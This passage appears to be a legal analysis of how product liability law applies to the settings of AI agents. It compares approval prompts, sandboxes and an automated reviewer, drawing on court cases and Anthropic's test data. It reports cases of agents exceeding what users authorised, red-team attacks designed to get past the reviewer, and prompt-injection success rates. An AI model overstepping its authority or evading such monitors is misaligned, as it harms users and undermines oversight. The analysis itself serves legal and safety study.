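The Supreme Court of California restricted the consumer-expectation test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). A skidding car had hit Terri Soule's Camaro near the front wheel, which broke loose and collapsed backwards. She argued that this had crushed the floor into her feet and broken her ankles, while General Motors blamed the force of the crash. The court held that ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel bracket should behave in such a collision, so the trial judge should not have given the jury that test. Soule kept her $1.65 million award because both sides had relied on expert evidence, so the mistake had probably not affected the verdict.

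Since then, California has reserved the test for cases that users' everyday experience of a product can settle. The court's examples were cars that explode while idling at a stoplight, lose their brakes on leaving the dealership, or catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. In these cases, the supplier cannot defend the design with expert evidence that it was a sensible compromise. A claimant who can use the test therefore does not need the argument's third premise, that a safer design was available at acceptable cost.

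General Motors wanted the court to abolish the test, arguing that consumers' expectations are vague, unstable and often unreasonable, and that ordinary people know little about how safe a complex product can be. The court thought its new limit met most of these objections, and it refused to exclude all complex products from the test. In a 1982 case about a city bus, for example, it had let jurors judge the lack of a grab bar near a passenger's seat without expert help, because they knew what happens when a bus turns sharply.

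The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows how hard the limit can be to satisfy. Mallory Harcourt had left the key fob in her four-day-old Tesla with the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and ran into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. The car had an optional setting that required a PIN to drive it. Harcourt had not read the manual and did not know about the setting, but testified that she would have turned it on if she had known. She was in a similar position to a PraisonAI deployer who never set the secret token.

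Harcourt relied only on the consumer-expectation test. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, and the appeals court agreed. It accepted that drivers may well expect a two-year-old to be unable to start a car. But nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, nearly every product that injured someone would be defective. Harcourt had to name a safety feature that ordinary drivers expect. She mentioned the lack of a start button but did not explain why drivers would see that button as a safety measure.

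Harcourt lost because she had given up the risk-utility test, not because the court found the car safe. The trial judge had said that she might be right about the defect. Someone suing over an agent's settings would be unwise to give up that test.

### Whether users know what to expect of an agent

A supplier will argue that ordinary people know even less about agents than about cars. *Harcourt* supports this, because the court doubted that expectations about ordinary cars carried over to a car with so many unusual safety features. By the same reasoning, a court may not learn much about an agent from what people expect of a word processor.

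People bring some simple expectations from other software. They have logged in to email and bank accounts for years, and they are used to programs asking before permanently deleting something. They expect a networked program to have a login much as they expect a bus to have a grab bar. They have no similar expectation of a sandbox, since most consumers have never heard of one and developers have no common practice to rely on.

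Expectations can also develop as a technology spreads. The California Court of Appeal recounts that one court applied the test to air bags in 1995 because they had become commonplace, though another refused to in 1999 after a similar low-speed crash. Agents could also become familiar, but they change faster than air bags. After Anthropic made auto mode the default, for example, Claude Code users may have had to relearn when the tool would ask for permission.

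### Whose expectations count

The test could apply to coding agents even though the general public does not use them. In a footnote to *Soule*, the court suggested that the expectations of a specialised product's actual users could count, and that experts could testify about what those users expect. For Codex or Claude Code, those users would be developers, so surveys and usage figures could become evidence, though they would be open to interpretation. Heavy use of bypass mode, for example, could mean that developers expect it to be safe or that they know the danger and accept it.

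Developers' expectations are a worse standard when the agent harms a stranger. The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Horst v. Deere & Co* (2009), a case about a riding lawn mower. The mower normally stopped its blades when the driver reversed, but the driver could press a switch to override this. Michael Horst used the override, did not see his two-year-old son behind him, and severed both of the boy's feet. The family argued that, because the victim was a bystander, the jury should have asked what an ordinary bystander would expect of a mower.

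The court refused, reasoning that a bystander may never have heard of the product and that nobody can say who the ordinary bystander is. For a combine harvester, it could be the farmer next door or a city dweller who doesn't know what the machine does. The court also did not want the same design to be defective when it hurt a bystander but acceptable when it hurt the user. Bystanders can sue in Wisconsin, but they have to show that the product was more dangerous than its ordinary users would expect.

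The mower's override switched off whenever the driver moved forward again, so it resembles a bypass flag that lasts for one session. If a developer uses such a flag and the agent wipes a client's server, the client would have to show under *Horst* that the tool was more dangerous than developers expect. But developers expect bypass mode to be dangerous. The client's one remaining argument under the decision is that users also expect products to be reasonably safe for other people. A developer might accept that an agent could ruin the project on their own laptop without expecting it to reach somebody else's machine.

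Few states rely on the consumer expectations test as heavily as Wisconsin. The State Bar of Wisconsin quotes an earlier dissent in which Justice Sykes placed the state in a "rapidly dwindling minority" that used only this test for design defects. A concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Horst* decision repeated the phrase "nearly universally reviled" and urged the court to adopt the Third Restatement's approach, which the court has not fully done. Stafford Rosenbaum's *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2023), a law firm's analysis, reports that in December 2022 the court voted four to three to keep consumer expectations as the standard for whether a product is unreasonably dangerous.

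### Three cases

The test gives different results for different settings, as three hypothetical products show.

A consumer installs a messaging assistant by following the standard instructions, which leave it open to the internet with no login. A stranger finds it and tells it to delete the owner's photographs. This case suits the consumer expectations test, provided that the owner follows *Harcourt* and complains about the missing login, not just about the surprise. The supplier will reply that ordinary people know nothing about ports and network bindings. But under *Soule*, experts may explain how a product failed as long as jurors can judge the failure itself. A California appeals court took a similar view in 1985, after a plate on a loading dock suddenly flew apart, and imagined a juror thinking, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

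The claim is weaker if the owner opened the assistant to the internet, as many OpenClaw owners probably did. The accident then depends on a series of choices by the owner, and a court could decide, as in *Harcourt*, that ordinary users have no settled expectations about such a series. The owner could still argue that a program should not accept outside connections without a login, no matter how it was exposed.

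If a developer starts a coding agent with a flag that has "dangerously" in its name and the agent deletes the wrong files, the developer's claim will probably fail under the consumer-expectation test, because the flag's name described the danger. In California, the developer could still use the risk-utility test.

The developer has a better argument if the flag removed more protection than users expect. OpenAI's long flag for Codex mentions both approvals and the sandbox, but the short form, `--yolo`, mentions neither. Someone who learned the short form from a colleague might expect the prompts to stop and the sandbox to remain. The developer would need evidence that other developers commonly make the same assumption. The argument is also better if the tool saves the setting in the project, since the next person to open the project never typed the flag or saw the word "dangerously".

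An agent may have a mode labelled "safe" that runs any command not on a short list of dangerous ones. The closest comparison is *McCabe v. American Honda*, a 2002 case about an air bag that did not inflate. McCabe testified that she had bought a car with an air bag for safety reasons and expected it to work in a high-speed, head-on crash. Honda had an expert's opinion that the air bag had performed as designed, but the court still applied the consumer-expectation test. The agent's supplier would likewise have a weak defence if it could argue only that safe mode had worked as programmed.

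It is hard to decide what protection users should expect from the word "safe". Some might expect the agent to ask before deleting anything, while others might expect only that it cannot format the disk. PraisonAI's "No network access" label would be easier to judge because it described a specific restriction, and some programs could still connect.

### Geistfeld's case for expectations

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that courts should restore an expectation-based standard for AI. His view may be influential because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

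Geistfeld's argument starts with the Third Restatement's rule on manufacturing defects, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This works for an air bag because the manufacturer chooses the physical conditions that should trigger it. If the air bag responds to those conditions as designed, it has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger gets hurt. But developers typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harm the measure was meant to prevent is then a departure from the developer's intention, and the developer would be strictly liable for it, however good the design and however unavoidable the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

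This concern applies to some permission controls more than others. A Claude Code rule that blocks `git push` has a definite trigger, like an air bag. A classifier meant to stop dangerous commands fails whenever it lets one through. Under the approach that Geistfeld criticises, Anthropic could be liable for each failure, while a supplier that never built a classifier would not be liable on that ground.

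Geistfeld would return to what he considers the original basis of section 402A, a kind of warranty that a product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Because this warranty is part of tort law, a seller cannot disclaim it in a contract, and the victim need not have bought anything from the seller. The court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect the measure to remove every risk, so one missed command would not prove a malfunction.

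This is a sensible way to judge a classifier, though courts could reach a similar result by accepting that the supplier intended to reduce harm, not eliminate it. It helps less in deciding whether easy misconfigurability is a defect, because Geistfeld is concerned with safety measures that fail while they are on, whereas a bypass flag works as its supplier intended. His approach also gives suppliers a reason to warn users about everything, since warnings lower users' expectations. Much would therefore depend on what courts accept as an adequate warning.

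### When users get used to bad products

If the law protects only the safety people expect, an unsafe design that becomes common can lower the standard for the whole market. If every supplier dropped the sandbox from its coding agent, developers would eventually stop expecting one, and suppliers would be less likely to be held liable for leaving it out.

The same thing could happen with approval prompts. If developers learn that most prompts give them little information, they will come to expect that.

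The judges in *Barker* anticipated that a manufacturer could argue its product met expectations simply because consumers already knew the rest of the product line. They refused to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. They cited a 1972 case in which a jury could find a power mower defective even though anyone could see its unguarded hole.

California deals with this by keeping both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. According to a note to the state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the tests are alternative ways to prove a defect, and passing one is no defence to the other. If users come to expect less safety, a claimant can still argue that the risks outweigh the benefits. That argument is not available as a separate test in a state that relies on expectations alone. In *Horst*, the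 Wisconsin judges accepted that a manufacturer may avoid strict liability just by selling a product whose dangers are open and obvious.

### What people may expect in Europe

Under Article 7 of the European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's text make this an objective standard, based on what the public at large is entitled to expect. Therefore, neither developers' low expectations nor one victim's high ones determine whether a product is defective. The standard also largely avoids the problem in *Horst*, because the public includes people who have never used the product.

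Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 bear directly on agent settings:

- **Presentation and instructions.** These would include a "safe" label, and probably a sample configuration file that recommends open access.
- **Reasonably foreseeable use.** This includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals give the example of someone who loses concentration while operating machinery, which is close to what happens when a tired developer clicks through a long series of prompts.
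- **Other products.** A supplier has to consider how its framework will behave when people connect it to products they can be expected to use with it. For OpenClaw, these would include reverse proxies and Docker.
- **The supplier's continuing control.** If the supplier can still change the product after release, a court can take into account when it gave up that control. A supplier that can update a bad default therefore cannot rely only on the day it first released the tool.
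- **The intended users' needs.** A court could require more protection in a household assistant than in a tool for system administrators.
- **Failure to prevent damage.** This applies to products whose whole purpose is to prevent it, such as smoke alarms. A sandbox sold separately would probably qualify. A coding agent with a sandbox inside it probably would not, since its main purpose is to write code.

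The directive gives warnings less weight than Geistfeld's approach does, because under its recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The word "dangerously" would therefore not protect a supplier whose design was already defective. But a court might not find a clearly named flag in a professional tool defective, since developers sometimes need an agent to work unattended and the public may be entitled to no more than a clear choice. The open assistant and the misleading "safe" mode seem much more likely to be found defective.

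Article 7 also provides that a better version of a product does not by itself make the old one defective. Anthropic's switch to a classifier would therefore not prove that its approval prompts were defective. Without this rule, a supplier might hesitate to fix a bad default because the fix could be used as evidence against it.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, but the court must presume it in some situations, including an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use and a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The supplier can try to rebut either presumption. European courts have not yet applied these provisions because they cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May.

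### Rules that require safe defaults

The presumption makes safety regulation important to liability, and the European Union is about to regulate defaults directly. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. The Act's security requirements, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, include supplying the product "with a secure by default configuration" and letting users reset it to its original state. Like the liability directive, the Act does not cover free software supplied outside any commercial activity.

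The requirement has one express exception, for tailor-made products. According to Prighter's *Recital 64* (2025), which reproduces the Act's explanation, the product must be fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business customer, and the manufacturer and customer must explicitly agree to different terms. An ordinary subscription to a coding agent would not meet these conditions, so the supplier could not deliver it with insecure defaults just because the customer was a business. However, the requirement applies only "where applicable" and depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which leaves room for argument.

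The Act is taking effect in stages, and the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. If attackers exploited an open default, these reports could later help show what the supplier knew and when.

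*Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post from August, quotes a comment that still dates the Act's main requirements to 11 December 2027. New products will therefore fall under the liability directive for about a year before the law requires secure defaults. During that year, a victim can still argue that people are entitled to expect a login, but cannot yet use a breach of the secure-defaults rule to establish a presumption of defect.

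From December 2027, a commercial assistant delivered open to the internet without a login would be hard to defend. A bypass flag is different because the rule concerns the configuration the supplier delivers, and the flag is off until someone uses it. Suppliers may also argue that a cybersecurity rule covers attackers, not an agent that deletes files by mistake. That argument may fail because EU law's definition of a cyber threat includes any event that could damage a computer system or harm its users.

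Britain has a narrower rule. Since April 2024, manufacturers of internet-connected consumer devices may not give them all the same default password, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Each password must be chosen by the user or unique to the device, and a unique password must not be easy to guess. The rule does not cover an agent that someone downloads onto a laptop, because it applies only to devices and the software supplied with them, and it exempts most ordinary computers. It could still matter for agents indirectly, because British product liability law also refers to the safety that people are entitled to expect. A claimant could argue that the public is now entitled to expect no shared password on anything connected to the internet.

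### American enforcement without a rule

The United States has no general requirement for secure defaults, but the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has challenged some insecure ones as unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A hidden default fits this definition well because people cannot avoid a danger they have no reason to notice.

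In a 2011 case against FrostWire, the FTC alleged that the default settings of the company's file-sharing app for Android phones made users' existing photos, videos and documents public as soon as they set up the app. Someone who wanted to share ten photos out of 200 had to share them all and then withdraw the other 190 one by one. In the settlement, FrostWire agreed to stop using such defaults and to provide free upgrades that corrected the unintended sharing.

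ASUS, a maker of home routers, settled with the FTC in 2016. Its routers let people put files from a USB drive online, and the FTC alleged that the set-up program's default option gave anyone on the internet access without a password. The program did not explain this. The agency also objected that ASUS had set both the username and the password on every router to "admin". Hackers had reached the storage devices of more than 12,900 customers. ASUS agreed to run a security programme, with independent audits for 20 years, and to tell customers about security updates. Of the three cases, the ASUS case is the most similar to an assistant that its standard installation leaves open.

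In 2022 the FTC alleged that Epic Games had left live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers in its game Fortnite, where strangers bullied and harassed some of them. According to the complaint, employees had urged the company to change the default, and the control it later added for turning off voice chat was hard to find. Epic agreed to keep chat off for these players unless a parent, or in some cases the teenager, turned it on. It also paid a $275 million penalty, but for breaking a children's privacy law, so the amount does not measure the harm done by the default.

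All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true. No one decided whether the products were defective either, because the cases arose under consumer protection and privacy laws, not product liability law. The Third Restatement treats a product as defective if it violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, but a settlement is neither, and it binds only the company that signed it. Someone suing the supplier of an agent could use these cases as evidence that the industry knew about the danger of open defaults, but would still have to prove the defect.

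## Weighing the risk of a setting against its usefulness

A bypass flag can be a bad design even if it is exactly as dangerous as its users expect. A claimant can argue this under the risk-utility test, which compares the harm a design causes with its benefits. The comparison usually depends on the argument's third premise, that a safer design was available at acceptable cost. Suppliers of agent frameworks can choose from several safer designs. Asking a person before every action looks like the most cautious of these, but it did badly when Anthropic tested it.

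### How courts weigh a design

In *Barker*, the case about the high-lift loader, the Supreme Court of California made weighing risk against benefit the second way to prove a design defect. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, and what its cost and disadvantages would have been. The claimant has to prove only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because most of the evidence on cost and feasibility is technical and held by the manufacturer. This reasoning fits agent frameworks well, since a supplier may hold records of what thousands of users approved, while the claimant has only their own records.

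Texas instead puts the burden on the claimant, who must prove under a state statute that a safer alternative design existed. If the evidence about alternatives is thin, the same accident could therefore lead to liability in California but not in Texas.

Some courts work through a list of factors that, as New Jersey Courts note in a model jury instruction, come from a 1973 article by John Wade, a law school dean. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983) gives seven:

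1. how useful the product is to its user and the public
2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would be
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
4. whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive
5. whether users can avoid the danger by taking care
6. whether users are likely to know about the danger
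7. whether the manufacturer can spread the loss through its prices or insurance.

For agents, some of these factors favor the supplier and others favor the claimant. Developers usually know that bypass mode is dangerous, which favors the supplier, but their ability to avoid the danger by taking care depends on how many prompts they have already answered that day. Loss spreading favors the claimant, because a supplier with millions of sessions could cover many accidents by adding a little to the price of each session. Texas courts use a similar list that omits loss spreading.

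The Third Restatement's test is narrower. Under section 2(b), which the Texas Supreme Court quoted in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Showing that a slightly safer agent was possible is therefore not enough, because the claimant must also show that the one on sale was unreasonably dangerous.

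Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the section, defended it in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009). They found that in the great majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only if the claimant has plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative design. They also insist that the comparison is between versions of the same kind of product. A court would ask whether this supplier could have made a safer coding agent, not whether coding agents do more good than harm.

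The court in *O'Brien* went further, holding that a jury could find a shallow above-ground pool defective even if nobody knew how to make its vinyl bottom from anything else. A man had dived in, and his hands slid apart on the vinyl. New Jersey's model jury instruction now gives manufacturers a defence when no workable alternative existed. Few people suing over an agent's settings would need the older rule, because they can usually point to an alternative that some supplier already offers.

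### The Hand formula

Twerski and Henderson describe section 2(b) as a plain-language version of a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand wrote in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor in wartime, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called for help. The federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept him aboard.

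Hand reasoned that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (*P*), the loss if it happens (*L*), and the burden of the precaution (*B*). The owner should take the precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

For a product, the burden of an alternative design must be weighed against the expected harm that design would prevent, not all the harm the product causes. The burden includes lost usefulness as well as money. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania has adopted nearly the same test as one way to prove a defect, asking whether the probability and seriousness of harm outweigh the burden or costs of precautions.

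Hand also pointed out that the probability varies with time and place, and is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour. Bypass mode likewise poses little risk in an empty container but a lot on a laptop that holds the passwords to a company's live database. A supplier choosing one default for everyone has to average over these situations.

### Four safer designs

The table compares four alternatives to an agent that runs every command without asking. The last column is a judgment based partly on the usage figures described earlier.

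| Design | Harm prevented | Work obstructed | Likelihood that users switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Dangerous commands that the user notices | Frequent interruptions; no unattended work | High |
| Sandbox on by default | Damage outside the sandbox, even if nobody notices the command | Tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer | Moderate, but high for people with such tasks |
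| Automated review of each action | Most dangerous commands | Occasional mistaken blocks | Probably low |
| Bypass mode only inside a sandbox | The worst accidents in bypass mode | Unattended work on the computer itself | No switch, but users can work around it |

Courts examine such proposals closely. In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court considered a portable lift that tipped over, killing a worker, when his colleagues tried to move it with him 40 feet in the air. The claimants proposed four safer designs, and the court found serious problems with each, several of which have close equivalents in agent frameworks.

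One proposal was to chain and padlock the stabilisers and give the key to the worker on the platform, but the court objected that he could throw the key down. A bypass mode that works only inside a sandbox has the same weakness, because a determined user can give a container access to the whole disk and every password. The framework would detect the container and start, even though the container protected almost nothing. But many people who use bypass mode probably want the prompts to stop and aren't determined to get around the sandbox. For them, the restriction would prevent a serious accident with little loss of usefulness.

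Another proposal was to replace two of the lift's four wheels with a block, so that nobody could roll the lift while the platform was raised. That would have made a 1,000-pound machine harder to move every time. A sandbox similarly makes ordinary use harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A list of approved sites, like the one in Moltis, reduces these problems but does not eliminate them.

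The claimants also suggested that the platform should lower itself automatically if someone released a stabiliser. The court worried that the sudden movement could startle a worker near live wires. Under the Restatement, an alternative design is inadequate if it prevents one accident but adds other dangers that are just as bad. Automated review could in principle add such dangers. When Claude Code runs with nobody to ask, it stops altogether after the review repeatedly blocks its actions, which might leave a database change half finished. A supplier making this argument would need evidence that this happens often enough to matter.

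The last proposal, extra stabilising bars like those on mobile lifts, would not have prevented the accident, because the workers had released a different part. Similarly, an approval prompt does not prevent harm if the user would have clicked "yes" anyway.

Suppliers can also try to improve the prompts. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests that better interfaces for human oversight may be more feasible than safer models, and could count as a reasonable alternative design. He also warns that frequent alerts make people less vigilant, so a better interface may show fewer of them.

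### People compared with an automated reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For most other actions, a classifier replaces the approval prompts. It receives the user's requests and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier reasons about the action before deciding.

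Anthropic published a comparison of this system with human approval in August 2026, when it announced the new default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, since only the text on the screen had changed.

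The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have caught just six more commands than the reviewer did alone, and would still have missed 110.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

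The test setting may have made people look worse than they are. The code was not theirs, they had nothing to lose if it disappeared, and they may have wanted to finish. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and even the early rate of 17% is very low. The setting may also have helped the automated reviewer. A planted command can be easy to recognise because it has nothing to do with the user's request, whereas a real agent that does something dangerous is usually trying to complete its task.

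Anthropic's results from March suggest that real cases are harder. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The result also cannot show whether people would have done better, since some cases were included only because an employee had already refused the action.

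The March figures also show that Anthropic chose to accept some of these misses. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A claimant could call the first check alone a safer alternative design that the supplier had already built. Anthropic would answer that users will go back to bypass mode if the tool blocks one harmless action in twelve.

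Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

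These rates cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, so the comparison could change if it flagged one mode more often than the other. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Then about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would be harmful, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic did not report how often the system flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose auto mode themselves at that time, so their tasks or habits may have differed from those of users who kept the prompts.

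Outside firms also tested the reviewer at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past it, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against each of several models. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% when Claude Code ran in bypass mode, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks. The effect of automated review was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it used its own automated reviewer.

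Anthropic has a financial interest here because it sells the agent, and auto mode lets customers run it for longer. It reports that business customers who adopted the mode complete about 25% more code changes. But it also published the 17% miss rate, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the same design would still have done better even if the study exaggerated the difference considerably.

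If the result is even roughly right, a default that requires the user to approve every action may be less safe than one that seldom does. In court, a claimant would then have to argue that the supplier should have given the user less control, while a supplier that required approval for every action could find that its most visible safeguard was the weaker design. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, but its data cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about someone using an agent to manage email.

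### A worked example

The Hand formula requires dollar amounts, which the studies do not supply. Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous commands in 10,000 sessions, and each one that runs costs $5,000. With no protection, the expected loss is $50,000. If people approve 86.4% of the commands, as in the August study, it is $43,200. If an automated reviewer allows 11%, it is $5,500. Automated review therefore costs $37,700 less in expected losses than human review, or $3.77 less per session.

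In general, the saving per session is

*f* × *L* × (*m*ₚ − *m*ᵣ)

where *f* is the number of dangerous commands per session, *L* is the loss from each, and *m*ₚ and *m*ᵣ are the shares that people and the reviewer miss.

This must be weighed against the cost of the review. Suppose the extra computing costs 20 cents a session, and the reviewer checks 50 actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. If each wrong block wastes a minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour, these blocks add an average of 20 cents, for a total of 40 cents a session.

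| Assumption changed | Saving per session | More than 40 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.77 | Yes |
| The reviewer misses 17% | $3.47 | Yes |
| People catch only 5% | $4.20 | Yes |
| Dangerous commands are a tenth as common, or cost a tenth as much | $0.38 | No, narrowly |
| People catch 95% | −$0.30 | No |

The answer depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous and how much damage follows, which the August study did not measure. It hardly depends on which of Anthropic's miss rates is right. The answer would also change if people were careful enough to match the reviewer, which would mean catching at least 89% of dangerous commands, or 83% if the reviewer's true miss rate is 17%.

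The table leaves out the time that people spend on prompts. If a developer spends three seconds on each of 50 prompts, the prompts cost $2.50 a session. At the detection rate in the study, they prevent only 68 cents of loss compared with no protection, so on these figures the prompts themselves fail the Hand formula. A person who catches 95% of dangerous commands will need longer. At 30 seconds a prompt, careful review costs $25 a session and is a better choice than the automated reviewer only if each dangerous command puts about $410,000 or more at risk. Some mistakes on a company's live systems could cost that much, which fits Anthropic's advice to keep a person involved there.

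In the August study, people approved 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. Even if the six that only people caught were unusually expensive, they would have to cost about $667,000 each to cancel out the 800 that only the reviewer caught, assuming those cost $5,000 each. A more serious concern is that people may give an agent longer and riskier tasks when it works unattended. Auto mode would lose its advantage if this led to nearly eight times as many dangerous commands per session. A weakness in one reviewer also affects everyone who uses it, so it could fail for many of them at once.

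The same method works for a sandbox. Suppose an agent asks for no approval but runs in a sandbox that limits the damage from each dangerous command to $500. The expected loss is $5,000, slightly less than with automated review. If a fifth of users switch the sandbox off, the expected loss rises to $14,000. Switching off the approval prompts matters much less on these figures, because even if every user did it, the expected loss would rise only from $43,200 to $50,000.

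Using both the sandbox and the reviewer reduces the loss to $550. But for a supplier that already has the sandbox, adding the reviewer saves only about 45 cents a session, barely more than its assumed cost. A claimant would therefore have a much stronger case against a supplier with neither protection than against one with only the sandbox.

### What a rival's safer default proves

Codex's built-in sandbox is useful evidence for a claimant suing the supplier of a coding agent without one, because it shows that including a sandbox is feasible. *Martinez* shows how such evidence can work. A tyre exploded while a man was mounting it on a rim of the wrong size. His expert argued that a stronger bead, the part that holds the tyre to the rim, would have prevented the explosion. Competitors had adopted that design by the early 1980s, and the manufacturer, Goodrich, began using it in some of its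 own tyres in 1991, a year after it made this one. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective.

Evidence about competitors' designs is rarely enough by itself to settle whether a product is defective. The Supreme Court of California's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018) concerned a pickup truck sold without standard electronic stability control. An expert estimated that adding it would cost $300 to $350 per truck. Toyota responded that no competitor included it as standard on pickups, and the jury found for Toyota. The court allowed the evidence about competitors because their choices may reflect their own experience of balancing safety against cost. But it also held that a product can be defective even if it has the same safety features as every other product on the market.

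The court was equally cautious about evidence that favours claimants, because other manufacturers may have paid too much for a tiny gain in safety, or the defendant's product may have a different design that makes the feature unnecessary. A supplier whose agent has no sandbox could make both arguments, and could add that its agent does a different job. A sandbox that suits a program for editing code may be useless for OpenClaw, which has to reach its owner's messages and accounts. Budgets may differ too, since OpenAI can afford engineering work that a small open-source project cannot.

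*O'Brien* distinguishes what an industry usually does from the state of the art, or what its knowledge and technology make possible. Usual practice can lag behind the state of the art, so even if most suppliers leave out a sandbox, that does not prove a sandbox is impractical, especially when at least two of the best-known tools include one.

### Judging a design after the accident

The user saw the dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, but a jury sees it by itself, after it has wiped a database. Jurors can therefore easily overestimate how well the approval prompt should have worked, and perhaps blame the user for a failure that nearly everyone in Anthropic's study shared.

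Hindsight can also make a safer design seem to have been available earlier than it was. *Barker* allows a jury to judge the design in hindsight, but Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for knowledge unavailable at the time of sale. Texas requires the alternative to have been feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control. Brundage (2020), writing from the defence side in *Getting Evidence of Industry Practice Admitted in Product Liability Litigation*, says that a new safety feature may have become cheap and common by the time of trial, and jurors may struggle to believe it was ever impractical.

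For agents, the dates could matter within a single year. Someone whose files an agent deleted in 2025 would have trouble proving that an automated reviewer as good as Anthropic's was feasible then. It would be easier to prove that a sandbox was feasible, because operating systems could isolate programs long before coding agents existed. A claimant with an old accident should therefore rely on the sandbox, even if automated review now looks like the better design.

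### What experts would lose

A safer design can make a tool worse for the people who use it most. An administrator may need an agent to change system files, which a sandbox is meant to prevent, and a researcher may want one to run overnight. The Restatement lets a court consider the range of choice among products, and Ausness lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that sometimes prevail over safety.

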